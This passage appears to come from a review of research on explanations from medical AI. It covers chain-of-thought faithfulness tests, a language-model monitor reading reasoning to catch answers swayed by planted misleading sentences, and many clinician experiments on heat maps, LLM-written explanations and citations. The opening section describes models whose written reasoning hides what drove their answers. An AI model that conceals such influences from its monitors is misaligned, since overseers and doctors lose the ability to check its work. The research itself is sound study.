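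This influence was easier to see in the models' full reasoning than in their final responses. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the full reasoning of the two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. The final responses of all three models mentioned it in 7% to 90% of cases, and least often when it was a bare assertion. When a response didn't mention the assertion, the model had usually followed it (in 61% to 88% of cases). Companies generally withhold the full reasoning of their leading models, so a doctor who uses one sees only the final response.

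Another language model, used as a monitor, caught 78% of the misled answers when it read the larger open model's reasoning, and it wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers. When it read final responses instead, it never caught more than 32%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful when it omits a hint, because a short text must leave things out and can be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models were allowed more computation, they mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The same objection may apply to Afolabi and colleagues' results, since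 they limited the reasoning to five steps.

Linzmayer and Elhadad provide some support for this view. They took 40 chains in which a small model had chosen the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each chain off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without that sentence, and let the model finish. The model often still arrived at the planted answer, so the written steps passed on the sentence's influence without mentioning it. When the misleading sentence was a made-up claim, the planted answer typically became at least 50% likely about a third of the way through the chain, compared with nearly three-quarters of the way when it was an assertion. But whatever researchers call the omission, it matters to a doctor, because she can't tell from the text that an old note determined the diagnosis.

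Other experiments test whether the steps affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the part of the question behind every step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence against the steps than it seems, because several of a patient's symptoms often point to the same disease, and losing one clue shouldn't change a sound diagnosis. The researchers also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but they compare the share of wrong answers corrected with the share of right answers lost, and very few answers were wrong to begin with. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

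Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tried to distinguish models that had good reason to keep their answer when a question changed from models that had overlooked the change. They altered important details in medical questions, such as the patient's age or whether an illness was acute or chronic, and examined both the reasoning and the answer. Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model could therefore usually keep its answer, but good reasoning should at least have mentioned the new detail. One model, asked about chronic mountain sickness, still discussed the acute form. The table gives the results for 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read.

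| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

A model might take in a detail without repeating it, so the researchers ran two more tests. They deleted or altered steps in the reasoning and let the model continue from there, which left accuracy almost unchanged in most models. They also asked nine of the models to answer without any reasoning, and the typical model did just as well.

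In the altered-steps test, the models could still see the question and may have solved it again. The 11 models were small by current standards, and answering multiple-choice questions may depend more on recall than reasoning. The 72.9% is therefore a poor guide to how the leading models would handle a complicated patient. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They avoid calling it unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what drove the answer.

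These tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but they can't show that a faithful one helps anybody. A printout of CheXNet's weights and calculations would be faithful but useless to a doctor. An unfaithful heat map might help a radiologist if it drew her attention to a nodule she had missed. It takes experiments with clinicians to find out whether an explanation helps them.

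## Experiments with clinicians: heat maps, similar cases and feature scores

Clinicians usually do better with good AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice is explained. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers therefore have to compare the same advice with and without the explanation.

### How to isolate an explanation's effect

In the most informative design, clinicians judge cases without AI, with an AI's output, and with the same output plus an explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference in their performance between the last two conditions. Researchers can randomly assign each clinician to one condition or have everyone complete all three, which requires fewer participants because each clinician's results are compared across conditions. But if the explained advice always comes last, practice may make it look better than it is, and tiredness may make it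 look worse.

Some of the AI's outputs must also be wrong. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, R the change in accuracy that the explanation causes when the AI is right, and W the change when it is wrong. Then

change in overall accuracy = (1 − e) × R + e × W

Suppose an explanation makes clinicians more willing to follow any advice, so that R is 4 points and W is −8 points. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points. If it is wrong in 40%, accuracy falls by 0.8 points. Researchers set the error rate e when they choose the cases, so the same explanation can look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another. W is also hard to measure, because each clinician sees only a few wrong outputs.

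Some experiments include no incorrect advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice that was always correct, and some of the X-rays had marks showing where the abnormality was. The marks helped physicians who were not radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, a limitation that its researchers acknowledge. An explanation that persuaded doctors to accept all advice would produce excellent results in either experiment.

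### Overall accuracy

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two descriptions came without AI and six with an AI's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to get explanations with the predictions and 231 to get the predictions alone.

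In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. Their software checks for signs that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The clinicians worked alone in the first phase and saw the software's diagnosis in the second. In the third, the software also listed the signs it had found and outlined them on the photograph.

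The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Nicolson and colleagues tested their prototype network, which estimates the age of a fetus, with nine sonographers and an obstetrician in training. Each participant judged 65 scans at every stage, with at least a day between stages.

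| Experiment | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 73.0% correct | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 66.2% correct | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 23.5 days' average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

The advice accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The further gains with explanations among the dermatologists, neurosurgeons and sonographers could easily be due to chance. All three groups also saw the explained advice last, so practice may have contributed. The explanations may have had some effect, but any average benefit was too small for the experiments to detect.

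The fetal-age model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the sonographers would have done better by copying it. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider gap between clinicians using AI and the AI alone. In its experiment, 87 optometrists decided whether to refer patients for glaucoma. They were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with an AI that was right 80% of the time. They were clearly rejecting a lot of good advice, but explanations didn't raise their accuracy.

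Another experiment found lower accuracy with explanations. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images alone, then ten with each of four versions of an AI that had scored 81% in testing. They were more accurate with every version than alone, but the more detailed versions helped less.

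| What the AI showed | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% |
| Diagnosis, probabilities and tumour location | 66.3% |
| All of these, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% |

The drop of about 7 points is statistically significant, but the explanations may not have caused it. Everyone used the versions in this order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could be responsible. Rezaeian and colleagues also don't separate the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones. Agreement with the AI fell slightly with the most detailed version, which suggests clinicians may have rejected some good advice.

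### When the AI is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues also showed clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case in which a biased model wrongly predicted pneumonia, and some clinicians agreed with the diagnosis even though the heat map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs. Other explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

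Clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points below the baseline with the biased predictions alone and 9.1 points below it with explanations, McKnight's Senior Living reported. Jabbour and colleagues put the difference at 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have made the fall slightly worse or reversed as much as two-thirds of it, but they almost certainly didn't reverse all of it. This should have been an easy test for heat maps, because the colour was visibly in the wrong place.

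Chanda and colleagues counted how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong. Agreement rose from 63.0% with the plain diagnosis to 67.9% with the explanation. There were only two diagnoses to choose from, so clinicians were right on these images only when they disagreed with the AI, and their accuracy fell from 37.0% to 32.1%. This change could be due to chance, since the interval runs from a 1.2-point fall in agreement to a 10.9-point rise. But agreement across all images rose significantly, from 77.1% to 79.5%, and nothing suggests that the clinicians became more selective about when to agree.

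Gomez and colleagues report clearer evidence of harm, because post hoc explanations made the optometrists rely more on the AI's incorrect recommendations. Each of the two types of explanation tested also moved the optometrists' decisions closer to the AI's.

Because estimates of a fetus's age are rarely exactly right, Nicolson and colleagues judged reliance by comparing the model's error with the error of the clinician's first, unaided estimate. Clinicians responded appropriately if they moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, and did not when it was further away. They did so for 65.8% of scans without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance (ignoring a better estimate) was about twice as common as over-reliance (following a worse one).

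A stated confidence level might warn clinicians about errors more directly than a heat map. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a second paper on the same 28 clinicians, reports that they trusted outputs less, agreed with them less and took longer over them when the AI's confidence was below 90%. That is the right reaction if low-confidence outputs are more likely to be wrong.

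The paper also concludes that high confidence scores made clinicians rely too much on the AI and lowered their accuracy, but its figures don't support this well. It reports a fall of 1.5 points with high confidence as significant (p = 0.020) and a fall of 8.7 points with low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). Estimates for the other outcomes are about equally precise in both groups, so the two p-values have probably been swapped. If so, accuracy fell when the AI's confidence was low, perhaps because those images were harder.

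### Marking a region or showing a typical case

In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere compared two kinds of explanation. They gave 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some of the 220 physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named, with a note that the AI considered it similar to the patient's.

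| | Region marked | Typical case shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, marking the region led to significantly better diagnoses. The differences were largest for two of the eight X-rays. For a broken rib, accuracy was 64% with a box and 46% with a typical case. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, it was 97% with a box and 80% with a typical case. A box around a broken rib shows the doctor where to look, so she can check the advice. But radiologists drew these boxes to imitate a high-performing system, and a real heat map would often be less precise.

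The difference for wrong advice could be due to chance, and the researchers caution that they may have had too few of these cases to detect an effect. More worrying, about three-quarters of diagnoses in both groups were wrong when the advice was wrong. Every physician got one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", defined as how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. Physicians aligned faster when the advice came with a box, whether it was right or wrong. If both accuracy differences in the table were real, the boxes would improve overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than 75% of cases. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the boxes and might not notice that doctors were checking the advice less.

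The benefit of a box also depended on the reader and on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with a box than with a typical case only if the AI's confidence was low, while the other physicians did so only if it was high. The researchers suggest that radiologists may be especially sceptical of a typical case when the AI is unsure, and that non-specialists may be easily swayed by a confident AI that points to a spot.

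A typical case illustrates the diagnosis but may not look much like the patient's X-ray. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tests a method that retrieves images for the clinician to compare with the new X-ray. This provides two safeguards, because the AI has to find the right images and the clinician has to recognise the same disease in them and in the new X-ray. Clinicians were more accurate with this method, especially radiologists who had little confidence in their own decision. This result fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when people can use them to check an answer.

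### Differences between clinicians

A small average effect can include large individual effects in opposite directions. Explanations made six of the ten clinicians who estimated fetal age more accurate and four less accurate. Two clinicians' average errors fell by 7.1 days each, while two others' rose by 4.4 and 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from the individual changes, runs from a reduction in error of about 4.5 days to an increase of about 1.7 days.

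Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve (r = −0.74 between their rating and the change in their error). But the clinician whose error grew most wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate. Another, whose error grew by 4.4 days, lost interest in the algorithm and stopped revealing its predictions, so the explanations may have kept her from benefiting from its advice.

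A hospital would want to know in advance who will benefit, but Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and earlier opinions of AI were not useful predictors. They also cite a prescribing experiment in which clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness didn't match how much it influenced their decisions. Their own study had only ten participants, so the correlation they found may not hold elsewhere.

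Among Chanda and colleagues' participants, 52 became more accurate with explanations, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same. Clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more. The group whose accuracy fell most reported rarely doing such examinations. Experts may be better at judging whether a sign the software lists is really there. If so, explanations may be least useful to the clinicians who most need help, although the correlation between experience and gain in accuracy was weak (0.2).

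These patterns might partly be noise, because a clinician's accuracy varies from one set of cases to the next even if nothing else changes. Researchers would have to test the same clinicians repeatedly, with and without explanations, to separate lasting differences from chance.

### Trust, confidence and acceptance

Explanations often change clinicians' attitudes more than their accuracy. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, participants given explanations rated their confidence in their own diagnoses 12% higher than with plain advice, and their trust in the AI's decisions 18% higher, but their accuracy rose by less than one point. Clinicians who become more confident without becoming more accurate are less likely to seek a second opinion on a wrong diagnosis, though the researchers present the increase in trust as a step towards using such systems in clinics.

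The clinicians also trusted the AI's diagnoses about equally whether the system displayed high or low confidence, with average ratings of 6.95 and 6.96 on a ten-point scale. Trust depended far more on agreement, averaging 7.55 when the clinician and the AI chose the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they didn't. A high rating may therefore show little more than that the AI confirmed what the clinician already thought.

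Explanations don't always increase trust. Trust stayed about the same across all four versions of the breast ultrasound system, and clinicians found the most detailed version harder to understand than the diagnosis alone. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding. Most participants already had a positive view of the output alone. In Nicolson and colleagues' experiment, clinicians became less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning to estimate fetal age in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the experiment.

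*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested feature scores on 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of ordering blood products before operations. They made decisions about six written cases before and after seeing the AI's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice, a score that Nicolson and colleagues also use:

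weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If a surgeon first plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends six and she settles on five, the score is (2 − 5) / (2 − 6) = 0.75. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

| Participants | Advice alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
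| Senior staff | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The clinical explanation increased acceptance, and clinicians also rated the system higher for trust, satisfaction and ease of use. Acceptance rose less in surgical departments (from 0.48 to 0.58), where the increase could be due to chance. The clinical explanation always came with the SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show how well it would work by itself.

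Greater acceptance does not mean better decisions either. The surgeon in the example scores 0.75 whether the patient needs six units or two. If the patient needs two, she has relied too much on the advice, and a more persuasive explanation would do more harm.

### Time and effort

An explanation also takes time to read. Nicolson and colleagues' participants spent an average of 17.2 seconds on each scan with the model's estimate and 19.6 seconds with the explanation. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would add four minutes per 100 scans. A hospital might accept that only for a clear gain in accuracy.

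Clinicians took about 55% longer over each image with the most detailed version of the breast ultrasound system than when it gave only a diagnosis. Marking the tumour's location raised their stress ratings by about 0.4 on a five-point scale, although they didn't find the task more mentally demanding.

Decision speed is hard to interpret without data on accuracy. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians spent about four seconds less on advice with a marked region than on advice with a typical case. They may have saved time because a box is easier to check, or because they didn't check it. When the advice is wrong, a slower decision may be better for the patient.

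*Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' speed, accuracy, opinions and workflow. It covers treatment as well as diagnosis, which matters because an explanation that helps a doctor recognise a disease may not help her choose between an operation and eye drops.

### Limits common to the experiments

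Nearly all the participants judged stored images or written cases, and no patient's care depended on their answers. They couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Doctors might check advice more carefully when a mistake could harm someone, or less carefully at the end of a busy shift. The sonographers had to estimate fetal age by eye, whereas in practice they measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, so they may have relied on the AI more than they would in familiar work.

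Most of the samples are too small to show how explanations affect clinicians when the AI is wrong. For example, if the breast ultrasound AI was wrong in 19% of cases, 28 clinicians judging ten images each would see about 53 wrong outputs per version. Even if all these judgements were independent, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points between two versions could be due to chance. An experiment of this size could therefore fail to detect serious harm from an explanation of a wrong output.

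The error rates are artificial too. The Johns Hopkins team made a quarter of the advice wrong, and Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased some models. Clinicians who see several errors within an hour may be more suspicious of advice than those who use an accurate system for months. Most participants used the explanations only briefly, so the results can't show whether people learn to read them better or begin to ignore them.

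None of these experiments measured patients' health. Accuracy is an imperfect substitute, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Chanda and colleagues' measure gives equal weight to the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that clinicians identify correctly, but a missed melanoma can kill, while removing a harmless mole usually leaves only a scar. An explanation could make care safer without changing the score if it led clinicians to miss fewer melanomas but remove a few more harmless moles. It could also make care more dangerous if it had the opposite effect.

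## Experiments with clinicians and patients: explanations written by language models

A doctor has to work out what the coloured area of a heat map means, whereas a language model's explanation connects the signs in the image to a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suspect that this makes text more persuasive than pictures, especially for readers who can't judge whether the signs are really there. Recent experiments seem to conflict, as such text apparently helped radiologists, misled members of the public and made no clear difference to primary care physicians.

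### Skin diagnosis by the public and by physicians

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments with the dermatology software described earlier. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians each named the disease in 12 photographs, with up to three guesses for each. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of four kinds of AI output. One gave only the diagnosis and the model's confidence. The other three explained the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar cases or a paragraph written by GPT-4V.

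For every lay participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| AI output | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The outputs that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations simply made people more willing to follow the AI. After adjustment for differences between participants, wrong advice did significantly more harm with a written explanation than without one (p = 0.035).

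Written explanations did best overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, the two effects cancel out when

(1 − e) × 4.8 = e × 6.5

which gives an e of about 42%. With any AI more accurate than that, the text would raise average accuracy while making each mistake harder to catch.

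Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited textbook criteria that the photograph showed only partly or unclearly. Even poorly rated text was persuasive, and when the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people did about 12 points better with text than with a heat map. When the AI was wrong, the text also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

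The physicians had a much harder task, and working alone they put the right disease first for only 11.5% of photographs. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), but the difference of 8.1 points could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the diagnosis alone to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation.

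These figures come from a December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published version and adds that the difference for physicians was not statistically significant. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) report that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but omit that the difference was not significant. Readers could easily conclude that explanations make doctors less accurate, which the experiment did not establish.

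Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Suppose the AI is wrong about 100 photographs and a physician would have got 12 right alone. If she replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's in the other 88, she has followed bad advice 88 times, but her accuracy is unchanged. The lay participants started at about 70%, so bad advice could noticeably lower their accuracy. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of resistance.

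The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that experience protects doctors, because both groups did the same task. But one of the measures is flawed because it partly reflects skill. The researchers called participants deferential if all their correct answers were on photographs that the AI also got right, so a student who ignores the AI on a difficult photograph and makes her own mistake can count as deferential.

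The written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (r = 0.49) than when they worked without AI (r = 0.08). This might make care safer if physicians who are rightly unsure ask for a second opinion, but the experiment didn't give them that option.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a series of published diagnostic puzzles, and each included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

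The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. One gave a short answer, another listed five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, and the third reasoned step by step to a single diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Share who followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
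|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists in that group also did 7.2 points better than those with short answers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column of the table doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a short answer. They followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning. When a correct diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, 94.0% followed it in the step-by-step group and 81.2% in the short-answer group. They were right to accept the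 diagnosis, but the faults in the reasoning evidently didn't put them off. The two groups' outputs contained errors on different cases, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. Its accuracy was 80% with the reasoning and 75% with the short answer, a difference of one case in 20. If every radiologist got that case right with the reasoning and wrong with the short answer, the group's accuracy would rise by 5 points. The real effect was probably smaller, but better advice may still account for much of the 7.2 points.

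The researchers tried to correct for this with a statistical model that allowed for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage (p = 0.016). They also tried looking only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists were correct in 94.0% of these with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. As the researchers point out, this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI made most difference. Judging by the high scores, GPT-4 was also probably right in nearly all the remaining cases, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning helps radiologists to catch errors.

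The short answer could also include some explanation, in the form of the findings that pointed to the diagnosis. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version. Each group had only about 25 radiologists, so differences in skill may also have affected the result. After adjustment for experience and similar factors, the step-by-step version's advantage over the short answer was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. Radiologists rated all three outputs about equally helpful, so no one could have told from their ratings that one list of diagnoses misled most of them.

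The failure of the ranked list is perhaps the most surprising, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages readers from thinking of a sixth.

### Answers with citations

Citations are meant to let doctors check an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors use citations. Its lead researcher also led the 2024 melanoma experiment. The study's software, CORA, retrieves passages from dermatology texts for the language model Llama-4 Scout to use and cite in its answer. If the passages seem insufficient, CORA rewrites the query and searches again, up to three times in all.

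Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues then examined the cases in which either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both.

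| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians' judgments of whether a citation supported the AI's answer were a reasonable guide to its accuracy. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them thought a citation supported its answer and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the physicians relied on apparent support even when it was misleading. In 15 of the 17 cases in which they abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice, they had judged at least one citation supportive.

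Citations let doctors check an answer, as Fok and Weld recommend, but the physicians didn't always manage to do so. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues think such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look supported by evidence.

The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the mistakes, because the researchers recorded how well physicians thought the citations supported the AI's answer but did not vary that support at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may already have begun to doubt themselves and read the passages more favourably. The groups were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% who kept their right answer runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which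 right and wrong answers would appear with passages that support them, passages that merely share their topic, passages that contradict them, or no citations.

Because the study had no citation-free group, the cause of the overall 11.8-point improvement is also unclear. The AI's answer, the citations and the chance to reconsider may all have contributed. Searching for sources can make the AI more accurate. In a separate test on questions from recent case reports, searching raised Llama-4's accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2%, although the test covered only questions for which the search found enough material. A system with citations may therefore help doctors by being right more often, even if they never read the sources.

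The physicians probably read the passages more carefully than they would in a clinic, because they had to rate each one and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. But the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and seeing those names might have made the passages more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even randomly chosen citations increased non-experts' trust in an answer.

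### Physicians trained to use AI

Hospitals might hope to prevent such errors by teaching doctors how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

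Physicians given recommendations that contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, three with sound advice and three with faulty advice. If the errors affected only the three cases with faulty advice, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

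Training therefore didn't prevent ChatGPT's errors from misleading these physicians. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group that received diagnoses without reasons, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's reasoning made the errors more convincing. The trial is mainly useful here as a warning against assuming that physicians generally resist wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions also misled even very experienced readers, though less often than beginners.

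### AI advice before or after the doctor's own judgement

A hospital can show doctors the AI's output immediately or require them to record a diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders in both of their experiments. Participants who saw the AI's output first later reconsidered the photograph without it, so everyone made two decisions and had the same information overall. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians.

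The researchers nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, because seeing the AI first tended to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the share classed as deferential was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of output and order, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point increase is only three or four people.

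Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, found some evidence for the opposite order. They randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis of written cases either before or after making their own. In both groups, GPT-4 then produced a table comparing the two analyses, with a critique of each diagnosis, and the clinicians could question it further.

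The clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The 3-point difference between going first and second could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment, clinicians did 8.9 points better when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

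This doesn't necessarily contradict the concern about deference. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so clinicians would usually benefit from deferring to it. An independent first diagnosis should help when GPT-4 is wrong, but the trial didn't report those cases separately. When the AI went second, clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so some clinicians abandoned better answers.

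The AI's answer can also be influenced by the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 had. It had apparently started from the clinician's answer. A second opinion like this could reassure a doctor who has made a mistake. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's diagnosis, then withholding its output until she has recorded hers. The physicians who used CORA worked in this order, and CORA's answers did not depend on theirs. The same was true of the participants who decided first in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. This order doesn't prevent every error, since some of CORA's users still gave up right answers.

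### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Task | AI's error rate | Own answer before seeing AI | Compared explained with unexplained advice |
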